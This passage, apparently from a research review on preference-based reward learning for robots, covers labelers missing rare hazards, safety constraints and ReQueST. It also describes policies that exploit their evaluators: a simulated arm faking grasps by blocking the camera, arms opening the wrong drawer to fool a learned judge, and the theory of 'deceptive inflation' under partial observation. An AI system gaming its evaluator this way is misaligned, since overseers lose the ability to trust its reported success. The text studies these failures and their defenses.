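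Research on driving suggests that people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether they contained a hazard. When 4 percent of the clips contained one, drivers missed hazards more than twice as often as when half did. They had become less willing to answer "hazard", though their ability to tell hazards from safe scenes had apparently not declined. The effect persisted when drivers could correct their answers, and warning them about it beforehand didn't help.

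*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these answers with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips, drivers missed at least twice as many hazards when hazards were rare.

These figures may not apply directly to robot clips, which last several times as long. The effect was also smaller when drivers weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and labelers usually get no such feedback. On the other hand, the drivers were looking for hazards, while a labeler is usually looking for the better clip. The effect probably has the same direction for labelers, but its size is unknown. The earlier example's assumption that people notice half of the rare hazards they see is therefore a guess.

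### Hazards that other qualities outweigh

A labeler may see a collision and still prefer the clip. One participant in the *FARPLS* interviews at first thought it essential that the robot not knock over cans. After seeing the arm knock one over and still pick it up, he gave collisions a lower priority.

An accident can also seem unimportant when the run ends well. In *SafeCasa*, 41 of the 83 unsafe runs still completed the task, for example because a dropped object happened to land in the right place. Luo and colleagues call this *unsafe success*. A labeler who mainly checks whether the glass is on the shelf would approve of such a run.

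A reward model that adds up per-step scores may let speed offset a collision, even if labelers reject every clip that contains one. Suppose the model gives 0.2 points per step for moving quickly and 0.1 for moving slowly, and subtracts 2 points for a collision. Over a 30-step clip, a fast arm that hits a glass scores 6 − 2 = 4, and a slow, careful arm scores 3. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer the clip with the collision.

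If people choose the careful arm every time, training will increase the penalty. Suppose it reaches 8 points. The fast arm now scores −2 and the careful one 3, so the model predicts that more than 99 percent of people will choose the careful arm. This prediction almost matches the answers, so training then increases the penalty only slowly.

But the robot trains on whole runs. Over 300 steps, the fast arm collects 60 points and the slow one 30. A fast arm that hits one glass still scores 52, and one that hits three scores 36. The policy therefore learns to move fast and hit glasses, although no labeler preferred a clip with a collision. Comparisons of short clips only show that a collision is worse than a few seconds of slowness, not whether it is worse than a whole slow run.

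Setting a very large penalty by hand can also keep training from settling on a working policy. In an experiment from *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, described below, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent that lost 1 point whenever it fell off a cliff. Training failed in this way when they raised the penalty to 5 or 10 points.

### Marked frames, force readouts and practice

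*FARPLS* gives some reason to add marked frames and measurements to the labeling screen, since people became more consistent without finding the work more mentally demanding. Several participants wanted the tool to always display the features that video can't show. The version they used charted only the most unusual measurement of each run, so a worrying force might not appear if another measurement was more unusual. One participant also asked for a measure of each collision's severity, because some collisions were harmless.

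People use force information when they have it. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, surgeons who could feel the force on their instruments applied 1.96 newtons on average, compared with 2.53 for surgeons who couldn't. The surgeons were controlling the robot, however, not judging a recording of it.

Marking the wrong moments could cancel the benefit. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested warning beeps during road clips of one to five seconds. When every clip contained a hazard, the beeps helped drivers respond faster. In a second experiment, where half the clips were safe and some beeps were false alarms, the beeps did not make drivers faster or more accurate at detecting hazards, even in a group whose signal was right 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was already around 93 percent, which left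 little room for improvement, but the drivers may also have learned to ignore the beeps. A labeling tool that marks every harmless touch could have the same effect. *FARPLS* avoided this problem partly because a simulator records every contact exactly, which a real robot can't do.

Practice is another option. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of rare targets in visual search tasks. The paper describes earlier research that tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. The only one that helped was interrupting the trials, which had rare targets and no feedback, with bursts of trials that had common targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

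A labeling team could copy this by starting each session with a dozen clips, half with known hazards, and telling labelers which ones they missed. False alarms would matter less here than in airport security, because a second person can review the flagged clips later. Nobody appears to have tested this with robot clips.

### Separate safety labels and constraints

A team can ask about safety separately so that speed doesn't outweigh a collision. Under each video, the labeler answers "Did anything unsafe happen?" and, if so, marks when. These answers can show that both clips in a pair were unacceptable, so they also provide the zero point that comparisons lack. The program trains a second model on the answers to predict how likely each moment is to be unsafe.

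That model can be used to set a *constraint*, which means the program looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay below a fixed accident rate, such as one predicted collision per hundred runs. If the model only added another penalty to the reward, the robot could again make up for collisions with speed. In the earlier example, the fast arm that hits one glass per run exceeds the limit, so the program rejects it despite its 52 points. A common way to enforce the limit is to raise the collision penalty during training while the robot exceeds the limit, and lower it once the robot is safely below. The team has to choose an acceptable accident rate but doesn't have to guess the penalty.

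A constraint can also produce a robot that is safe because it does nothing. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested robot policies against written safety rules and found that between half and four-fifths of each policy's apparent safety came from runs where the robot never engaged with the objects in its task. Tests should therefore report *safe success*, the share of runs that complete the task without an unsafe event. In *SafeCasa*, the robot completed the task in 77 percent of runs, but did so safely in only 69 percent of all runs.

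Alternatives that require less labeling look weak so far. In the *MANIGUARD* tests, more demonstrations of the same kind didn't improve safe success on tasks the robot hadn't mastered, and stating the safety rule in its instructions had inconsistent effects.

Programs can learn to recognize some hazards from labeled examples. *WAtcher* (2026) includes a separate hazard detector, trained on recorded contacts, drops and movements that reach the limit of a joint. In a test, the detector missed 5 of 100 hazardous cases. Two of these were joint-limit movements, which people would probably also find hard to see.

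These studies show that safety can be labeled and detected separately, but not that training on people's safety labels makes a robot safer. Kim and colleagues plan to use a model trained on their labels as a reward for robots but have not yet done so. A constraint also covers only the hazards the labels cover. If labelers can't see that the gripper is squeezing too hard, the second model will predict that the squeeze is safe.

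### Asking about hazards before the robot meets them

Instead of waiting for a rare accident to turn up in a clip, a program can create a clip of one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that does this. It first trains a model on recorded behavior to predict what will happen after each action, which gives it a learned simulator. It then uses this simulator to produce four kinds of imaginary trajectory:

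- ones on which several reward models disagree;
- ones that the reward model scores highly, to expose behavior that exploits its errors;
- ones that it scores very low, to check that it recognizes danger;
- ones unlike anything a person has labeled.

The program searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory fits one of these four purposes, and p is its probability according to the learned simulator. The constant λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. If λ is zero, people may get clips that make no sense. If it is very high, they get only ordinary behavior, and the rare hazards disappear again.

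A person labels each moment good, unsafe or neutral, the program updates the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The robot acts in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with the reward model. Reddy and colleagues used these labels instead of comparisons but say comparisons could also work.

In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered one. The competing methods learned to recognize none of them, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. But a program played the user, so the test didn't show whether people can judge imaginary clips.

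Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with people in a simulated three-dimensional world, where an agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a platform. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world by keyboard to provide data for the learned simulator. Contractors then spent another 10 hours labeling clips that the simulator generated. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how good or bad every moment was, with negative values when the agent was near the edge.

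The table compares the resulting agent with one that learned from the true reward by trial and error.

| | ReQueST | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Falls during training | 3 to 20 times fewer | More than 900 |
| Apples collected, out of 3 | 2 | 3 |

All the falls during ReQueST's training came from contractors who slipped off the edge while exploring. Leaving out the recordings of those falls made no significant difference to the final agent's safety, so the learned simulator didn't need examples of them. However, the agent was less capable and relied on a hand-written bonus for eating apples.

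When contractors labeled clips only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 imaginary clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Rare events are hard to learn from in an imaginary world too, unless the program is designed to search for them.

ReQueST addresses only hazards that no clip shows. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize an unsafe state, or one close to it, when they see it. A learned simulator that predicts images can't make contact force visible, and a labeler can overlook a simulated collision as easily as a real one. The method also works best when danger builds up gradually, as it does when someone walks toward a cliff. As an example of sudden danger, they describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that becomes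 unsafe as soon as the gripper opens. They suggest that the simulator might learn about such accidents from dropped plastic cups, but they did not test this or try the method on a physical robot.

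## Robots that exploit what the evaluator cannot see

A labeler who overlooks a collision accepts one bad clip. An oversight that makes a failure look like a success is worse, because the policy then earns reward for that kind of failure and learns to repeat it.

### The faked grasp

OpenAI described the best-documented case in its 2017 announcement of the method. A simulated robot had to grasp an object while people compared clips of its attempts. It learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

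OpenAI described the case in three sentences and an animation. It gave no figures for how many comparisons people made, how many training runs ended this way or how well the robot grasped after the fix. Later retellings add little. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress that people watched from a single viewpoint, but otherwise rely on the same announcement.

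The trick works because a single camera image gives little information about distance. If the camera is one meter from the object, a hand that stops 10 centimeters short can cover the object just as a grasping hand would and look only about 11 percent larger (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). Few viewers know exactly how large the hand should look, but lines in the scene give them something to compare it with.

### How training produces a fake without intent

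The ordinary training loop is enough to produce this behavior:

1. The arm starts by moving at random. In a few clips, the hand happens to pass in front of the object. Real grasps are rarer because the fingers have to close in the right place.
2. Labelers compare one of these clips with one where the hand is plainly somewhere else. They pick the clip that looks like a grasp.
3. The reward model fits their answers by giving high scores to positions between the camera and the object.
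4. The policy earns more reward in those positions, so it moves there more often.
5. New clips show more covered objects. Labelers can't distinguish them from real grasps, so a real grasp earns nothing extra.

Suppose 100 early attempts include 2 real grasps, 10 fake grasps in which the hand only blocks the evaluator's view of the object, and 88 obvious misses. If training eliminates the misses and leaves the ratio of fake to real grasps unchanged, the robot fakes five grasps for every real one. The ratio would probably get worse in practice, since holding a hand in front of an object is easier to repeat than grasping it.

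None of these steps requires the robot to represent the camera or the labeler. The policy is exploiting the reward model, but in this case the reward model correctly predicts which trajectories people choose. Asking people for more comparisons from the same view therefore only reinforces the mistake.

### Other fooled evaluators

The faked grasp is almost the only case in which the judges were people. The crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues contains a different kind of mistake. It includes still frames of the gaits that a simulated walker learned from people's answers. One frame of the "walk" gait shows both feet off the ground, so that gait was actually a run. The frames of the "run" gait don't clearly show whether both feet ever leave the ground together, so the crowd may have taught the two gaits the wrong way round.

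This was an unnoticed error, not an exploit. The feet were visible, and there is no sign that the policy found an easier behavior that merely looked like walking. The labelers may have paid more attention to speed and posture than to whether one foot stayed on the ground. Fifty people already judged every pair, so adding more would probably not have helped.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) warns that learning agents quickly exploit any flaw in a learned *success detector*, a network that judges from an image whether a task is complete. *SERL* (2024), which presents software for training real robots, repeats the warning. Both papers treat the problem as well known and don't describe in detail how a particular robot exploited a detector.

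Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Training raised the success rate from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of runs in which the arm failed and pulled the upper drawer further open rose slightly more, from 14 to 25 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

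The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's scores explain the result. On the starting policy's runs, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the 0.32 average for all runs. Most failures were clumsy attempts with low scores, and training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer runs. A team that checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Unlike the people who watched the covered object, Robometer received video that showed what had happened, including which drawer had opened, but it still gave the wrong-drawer runs high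 scores.

General-purpose vision-language models (VLMs) have made mistakes much closer to the faked grasp. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn manipulation tasks from scratch with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 or one of Google's Gemini models provided the estimate, many policies ended with high estimated progress and almost no real success. These models sometimes mistook a blocked view for lifting, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Policies learned to arrange the objects, or even the camera, in ways that produced these mistakes.

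Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 runs by hand and assigned each failure one main cause. False detections of success caused 35 to 42 percent of failures with these judges, compared with 9 percent with SOLE-R1, their own model. The percentages are rough because the 100 runs were split among several judges.

*RoboReward* (2026) includes a run in which a real robot failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, yet the judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave the run 5 out of 5. Such an error becomes an exploit only if the robot learns during training to repeat behavior that the judge scores too highly.

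### What so few cases can tell us

The evidence that robots exploit human judges is essentially one anecdote. The evidence for learned judges is better but still limited. Wan and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no shared benchmark for how far a robot policy can exploit a learned judge. Developers report on the robustness of their own models. *CriticHack* appeared three months after that search ended and covers two tasks.

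This shortage doesn't mean that fakes are rare. People who are fooled by a fake label it a success, so nobody notices unless someone measures the outcome separately. Goals like the backflip have no such measure. Many experiments also use synthetic labelers, which answer from the true reward and can't mistake a covered object for a held one, so these experiments can't produce a faked grasp.

The cases don't show that fakes are common either. People publish anecdotes because they are surprising, and there is no count of robots that learned from human comparisons without cheating. The drawer results give rates for one arm and one task, with a second drawer placed where the robot could easily open it by mistake. A team can't use those rates to predict how often its own robot will cheat.

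### What training on a partial view maximizes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of a run. Let G be the run's *true value*, its total reward by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only observations, such as video from one camera, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced them. The *apparent value* is the average over these possible runs:

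G_obs = sum of (believed probability of each run × its true value)

Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between runs according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the runs' apparent values. A standard program treats the choices as if they reflected true values. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs up to a constant. The policy then maximizes the average of G_obs, which measures how good its behavior looks under the evaluator's beliefs.

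Four definitions describe what can go wrong:

- *Overestimation error* is the amount by which a run's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't.
- *Underestimation error* is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero if it doesn't.
- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are higher.
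- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is lower too.

The faked grasp is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. For example, an arm might hold every glass up to the camera for ten seconds before putting it away. The labelers become more certain that the glass is intact, but they would have preferred to save the time. Neither definition requires the robot to intend to mislead or impress anyone.

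The main theorem compares a policy that is optimal only for apparent value with one that is optimal only for true value. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem requires *deterministic observations*, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation. The surrounding analysis also assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that people follow the choice formula, and that their beliefs depend only on the observations, not on knowledge of the policy. The policy has access to the full state.

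The result follows from an identity that holds for every run:

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

The first policy has a higher average apparent value than the second but a lower true value. It must therefore have either a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

A partial view doesn't always cause harm, because the truly best policy may also look best to the evaluator. The theorem doesn't account for how hard each policy is to learn, although an easy way to fake success is presumably more likely to emerge than a difficult one. Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Lang and colleagues show that their analysis also covers Inverse Preference Learning, because it fits the same human choices.

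### A grasp with numbers

Suppose a robot can follow one of two policies. The honest policy grasps the object 30 percent of the time, and a grasp is worth 10. The faking policy never grasps the object, so it is worth 0, but 95 percent of the time it produces the same picture as a real grasp. Evaluators who see this picture think there is an 80 percent chance that the grasp is real, so they value it at 8. They recognize all other attempts as failures, worth 0.

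| Average per attempt | Honest policy | Faking policy |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Apparent value | 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 7.6 |
| Underestimation error | 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 | 0 |

Training on these evaluators' choices favors the faking policy over the honest one, 7.6 to 2.4, although the faking policy achieves nothing. This is deceptive inflation because the faking policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value. It also meets the definition of overjustification, but only because the robot never succeeds, so people have no successes to underrate.

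More skeptical evaluators would rank the policies the same way. If they believed the picture with only 20 percent probability, the apparent values would fall to 0.6 and 1.9. Both policies produce the same picture, so the one that produces it more often looks better at any level of trust above zero.

The ranking changes only if evaluators can distinguish some fakes from real grasps. Suppose a second camera exposes a share d of the fakes and never makes a real grasp look fake. The faking policy then appears to succeed in 0.95 × (1 − d) of its attempts, and the honest policy looks better if its success rate is higher than this.

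| Success rate of the honest policy | Share of fakes the camera must expose |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 30% | More than 68% |
| 60% | More than 37% |

A robot that rarely succeeds needs a nearly perfect check on its behavior, though a mediocre one may be enough once the robot is skilled. This suggests giving the robot some skill before it learns from people's judgments, for example by having it imitate demonstrations.

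### Showing the evaluator more

Depth cues like OpenAI's white lines take almost no effort to add, but they only help the evaluator judge distance. If the hand is at the right depth and hides the object, the evaluator still can't see whether the fingers have closed around it.

A second camera at right angles to the first would show a 10-centimeter gap. Another camera close to the first would add little because the hand could block both views. A wrist camera moves with the arm, and Schroeder and colleagues found that the gripper can block it at the moment of contact. In cluttered scenes, sometimes only one viewpoint showed clearly whether the robot was holding the object. More views also take longer to watch, and they help only if labelers look at the clear one.

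An evaluator can withhold reward when it is unsure whether the robot succeeded. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) does this for computer-generated videos of robots, using an AI judge that inspects disputed evidence and gives no reward if it can't verify an essential part of the task. This reduced mistaken rewards for failures and for clips where the outcome wasn't visible. *ARS* (2026) uses a similar approach for recordings of robots, with several VLM agents that choose what to look at and check one another's findings.

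SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when it couldn't detect whether the robot was holding an object. This made it harder to exploit, but some robots failed to learn the task because they got too little reward for near misses. Strict evaluators can also encourage overjustification, because a robot that gets no credit for unseen work can earn more reward by spending time displaying it.

### Checking the object instead of the picture

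Sensors in the hand don't depend on the camera's viewpoint. If a gripper's fingers close completely, they aren't holding anything, and a force sensor can detect contact that viewers can't see. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated runs that the robot had flagged as successful and tests whether its joint sensors or a camera can reveal which ones actually failed. The joint sensors provide some of the necessary information, but the paper calls this signal fragile. Touch also can't show whether the robot picked up the right object.

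A physical test is harder to fake. *QT-Opt* (2018) trained real arms to pick objects out of a bin. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the camera took a picture. The arm then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures were the same, the gripper had been empty, so an arm that only held its gripper in front of an object would earn no reward.

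The test still makes mistakes. The researchers examined 28 attempts by a skilled policy that the program had marked as failures, and 3 were real grasps. Small objects may change too few pixels to register. These mistakes deny the robot reward for successful grasps, so they slow learning but don't encourage cheating. The larger limitation is that the test checks only the outcome, so a robot that crushed a strawberry before dropping it back would pass. Some tasks, such as folding a shirt neatly, also have no comparably simple test.

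In simulation, a program can also edit the frames before the evaluator scores them. After each run, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames with Robometer. The upper drawer now appeared untouched, so opening it earned no credit. On the real arm, policies trained this way failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for ordinary Robometer training. Success rates were about the same for both methods.

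A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved didn't work, because successful runs also nudged the other drawers. The picture-changing method requires a simulator that tracks every object during training. It also wouldn't expose a faked grasp, because the hand would still be in front of the object.

### Searching for exploits

A team can look for exploits where they are most likely instead of waiting for a suspicious clip to appear. Singh and colleagues periodically took the new image that the success detector scored highest and asked a person whether it showed a success. A policy that exploits the detector has to produce high-scoring images, so this catches false successes with few questions. With 25 to 75 answers per training run, real robots learned to push mugs onto a coaster, drape cloth and shelve books in one to four hours of practice.

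VICE, which *SERL* includes, supplies counterexamples by adding every state the policy visits to the detector's training data as a failure. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced HIL-SERL, operators recorded extra examples that the detector might mistake for successes. These methods work when a person can see the detector's mistake or create an example of it, but a person who sees the same covered object from the same camera will call it a success again.

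Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. They run the starting policy 120 to 512 times, label the outcomes and calculate the reward model's average score for each type. If one type of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20 to 69 percent.

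The check can find a failure only if the starting policy already produces it and the person labeling the runs recognizes it. That person therefore needs better information than the reward model has. To judge a grasp, for example, they could walk around the table and look from another side.

For policies that have finished training, Wan and colleagues suggest a panel of judges that the policy never trained against. The team scores an early and a late version of the policy with both the training judge and the panel, then calculates

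share of the gain confirmed = panel's gain / training judge's gain

If the training judge's average rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the panel's rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the panel confirms 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percent, of the improvement. The rest may be exploitation. But the panel can help only if its members make different mistakes. If they all receive the same camera view, a covered object may mislead them all.

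### Modeling what evaluators believe

If a better view isn't available, a program could try to correct for what evaluators misunderstand. In the grasp example, people treat the picture as worth 8 because they believe it is real with 80 percent probability. Let g be the value of a real grasp and f the value of a fake. A program that knows their belief can conclude that

0.8g + 0.2f = 8

The values g = 10 and f = 0 fit the choices, but so do g = 8 and f = 8, or g = 0 and f = 40. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*, and more comparisons cannot remove it. A reward function that fits the choices perfectly can lead to worse behavior than ignoring the problem would.

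The researchers tested the correction in four toy examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard training failed in all four, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three. In one of those three, ambiguity remained, and they attributed the success to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose reducing the ambiguity by assuming that people value a few features of a run, such as whether the robot is holding the object, instead of every physical detail. A faked grasp then has the same value as an obvious miss, because the robot holds nothing in either case. If clips of obvious misses set that value at 0, the equation gives g = 10.

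The estimate of people's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. If the program assumed 60 percent instead of 80, it would calculate g = 8 / 0.6 = 13.3, which still ranks a real grasp far above a fake. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

But knowing that a real grasp is worth 10 helps only if the program can detect one. To do that, it needs information the evaluators lacked, such as touch sensor readings or a simulator's state, and a team with that information could often show it to the evaluators or use it to check the grasp directly. Evaluators' beliefs also differ from person to person and are hard to measure. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained AI models to represent these beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this on a robot.

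## Vision-language models as judges beside people or in their place

At four seconds per answer, a labeler can compare about 900 pairs of clips in an hour. That many comparisons were enough to teach the Hopper a backflip, but a reward model for many robots and tasks may need a million, or more than 1,100 hours of labeling. Developers therefore get many of their labels without human labelers. Some have a vision-language model (VLM) compare the recordings. Others build pairs in which the better trajectory is already known, for example by pairing a successful trajectory with a failed one.

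### Asking a model to compare two images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human labeler with a VLM. A person writes a sentence describing the goal. The program picks two camera images at random from the robot's practice and asks the VLM how well each one meets the goal. A second prompt repeats the VLM's analysis and asks which image better meets the goal, or whether there is no discernible difference. The program discards answers of "no difference" and fits a reward model to the rest using the Bradley-Terry formula.

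Having the VLM compare pairs of images worked at least as well as using labels computed from the true reward on every simulated task except cloth folding, or six of seven. Asking the VLM to score single images from 0 to 1 worked worse than comparisons on every task. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were 0, so the reward model probably learned to give 0 to everything. Like people, the VLM made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress.

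In the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. This also rules out a faked grasp, because a transparent hand can't block the camera's view of the object. They suggest that software could remove a real arm from the images, but it would have to guess what was behind the arm. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applied the same labeling method to existing recordings.

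### Robometer and pairs that come with an answer

Robometer, the reward model whose scores led an arm to open the wrong drawer in the CriticHack tests, gets its comparisons without asking a person or a VLM. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *ROBOMETER*) trained it on more than a million trajectories, which cover 21 types of robot and include videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts. They started from a VLM with four billion parameters and combined a loss for progress, a loss for comparisons and a smaller task of recognizing success.

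The progress loss uses only successful demonstrations. In a demonstration sampled at T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. For example, the fourth frame of an eight-frame video of an arm putting away a glass has a target of 4/8 = 0.5. Failed attempts get no progress targets because their progress may rise and fall.

For the comparison loss, the network processes two videos together and outputs a single number, z. The predicted probability that the first video is better is σ(z), so

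loss = −ln σ(z) if the first is better, or −ln(1 − σ(z)) if the second is

Here z isn't the difference between two separate scores, as it would be in the Bradley-Terry model, so the comparison loss doesn't directly raise the better video's progress score. It only changes the network that both outputs share. The robot then trains on the progress score.

The program builds three kinds of pairs:

- *Different outcomes.* Two attempts follow the same instruction, but one succeeded and the other failed, or one has a higher recorded progress score.
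- *Wrong instruction.* The videos show different tasks, and the program supplies the instruction for only one of them. That video wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- *Rewound video.* The program plays part of a successful demonstration backward, as if the arm were taking the glass off the shelf again. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

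Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions to test how well Robometer ranks attempts. They scored its rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties.

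| Reward model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress loss only | 0.31 | 66% |
| With comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 77% |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 82% |
| RoboReward (better of two sizes) | 0.50 | 75% |

Comparisons helped even without failed attempts, since the program can still build pairs from wrong instructions and rewound video.

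On a real arm, a policy that started at 20 percent success reached 85 percent within 45 minutes of practice using Robometer's scores, compared with 55 percent using RoboReward's. People only had to reset the scene. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70 percent with Robometer and 20 percent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 85 and 55 percent is a difference of 17 successes versus 11, and the true gap could be much smaller.

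### Whose preferences these pairs encode

The comparisons that Liang and colleagues say they obtained "without additional human annotation" still contain human judgments. Operators decided how to demonstrate each task, and evaluators scored progress on some of the attempts. The researchers also checked ten recordings per data source to find where the task really ended. Their rules for building pairs reflect their own judgments that finishing is better than failing, the requested task is better than any other, and forward is better than backward.

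Hardly anyone would dispute these rules, so the team could apply them a million times without asking anyone. But the rules cover only how much of its assigned task the robot completed. If one arm puts away the glasses quickly and noisily and another does it slowly and gently, both attempts count as complete, so the rules don't rank one above the other. Robometer can learn from pairs labeled this way that a glass belongs on the shelf, but not how much noise the owner would tolerate to save 30 seconds.

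A VLM that compares images could favor the gentle arm if the goal sentence asked for gentleness and the images showed it. If the sentence leaves a quality unspecified, the VLM's preference depends on its training. RL-VLM-F warns that the reward function and the policy may inherit the VLM's biases.

### Comparing moments within a run

Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress when something goes wrong. If a cup slips from the gripper on the way to a shelf, a progress target based on time keeps rising. Comparing the whole run with a better one doesn't show when progress was lost either.

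Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, therefore compare moments within a run. An annotator marks the drop, the moment before it and the moment when the robot has recovered. While the cup is on the table, the progress score p should be lower than at both of the other moments. If it isn't, training adds

penalty = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

where m is a safety margin. Suppose the scores are 0.6 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and m is 0.1. A score of 0.7 for the cup on the table gives a penalty of (0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.04, which disappears once the score falls to 0.5.

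The researchers compared this with whole-run preferences on four simulated tasks, measuring average success over training. Progress targets alone gave 19.6 percent, adding whole-run preferences gave 19.4 percent, and adding comparisons within runs gave 36.7 percent. This is consistent with Robometer's ranking results, because a model can rank whole attempts well and still reward the wrong steps, and the robot's reward in this test depended on how the score changed from step to step.

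On three real insertion tasks, policies averaged 60 percent success after 30 minutes of training with Event2Reward, compared with 38 percent for Robometer and 23 percent for a reward given only for success. A learned judge doesn't always help. On one set of ten simulated tasks, policies trained with Robometer ended at 56 percent, while those trained with the success-only reward reached 66 percent.

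### Model judges against people

Event2Reward's data also provide one of the largest direct comparisons between a model and people. GPT-5.6 Sol annotated 8,146 real-robot runs, and people annotated the same runs without seeing its answers. The model and the people agreed on the main category, such as a stall or an unrecovered drop, in 87.6 percent of runs. For the 1,370 runs with conflicts, including conflicts about timing, a reviewer annotated each run before seeing either version. The reviewers sided with the person in 1,079 runs and with the model in 230, corrected both in 47, and left 14 unresolved.

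Auditors checked 800 of the 6,776 runs without conflicts and found that about 3 percent of those needed correction, so agreement didn't guarantee a correct answer. If the reviewers and auditors were right, the model made an error in roughly 14 to 17 percent of runs and people in 3 to 6 percent.

Google's Gemini drafted detailed descriptions of failures for 29,500 of the 124,354 simulated runs in *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). On a subset, Gemini's annotations matched the human reference at 82.2 percent, again lower than the agreement between two people, which was 92.5 percent.

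The two figures behind the gap of about ten points may not be comparable, because Zhao and colleagues don't state which measure they used for the two people. Gemini's figure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of labels that appear in both annotations divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference lists two failures and Gemini's annotation includes only one of them, the Jaccard index is 1/2, or 50 percent. If we instead counted each of the scheme's 51 possible failure labels as a match or a mismatch, the same annotation would score 50/51, or 98 percent.

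The two figures also have different reference points, because the people were compared with each other, while Gemini was compared with a version in which a third person had resolved their disagreements. A fair test would score Gemini and each person with the same formula, against a reference made by other people.

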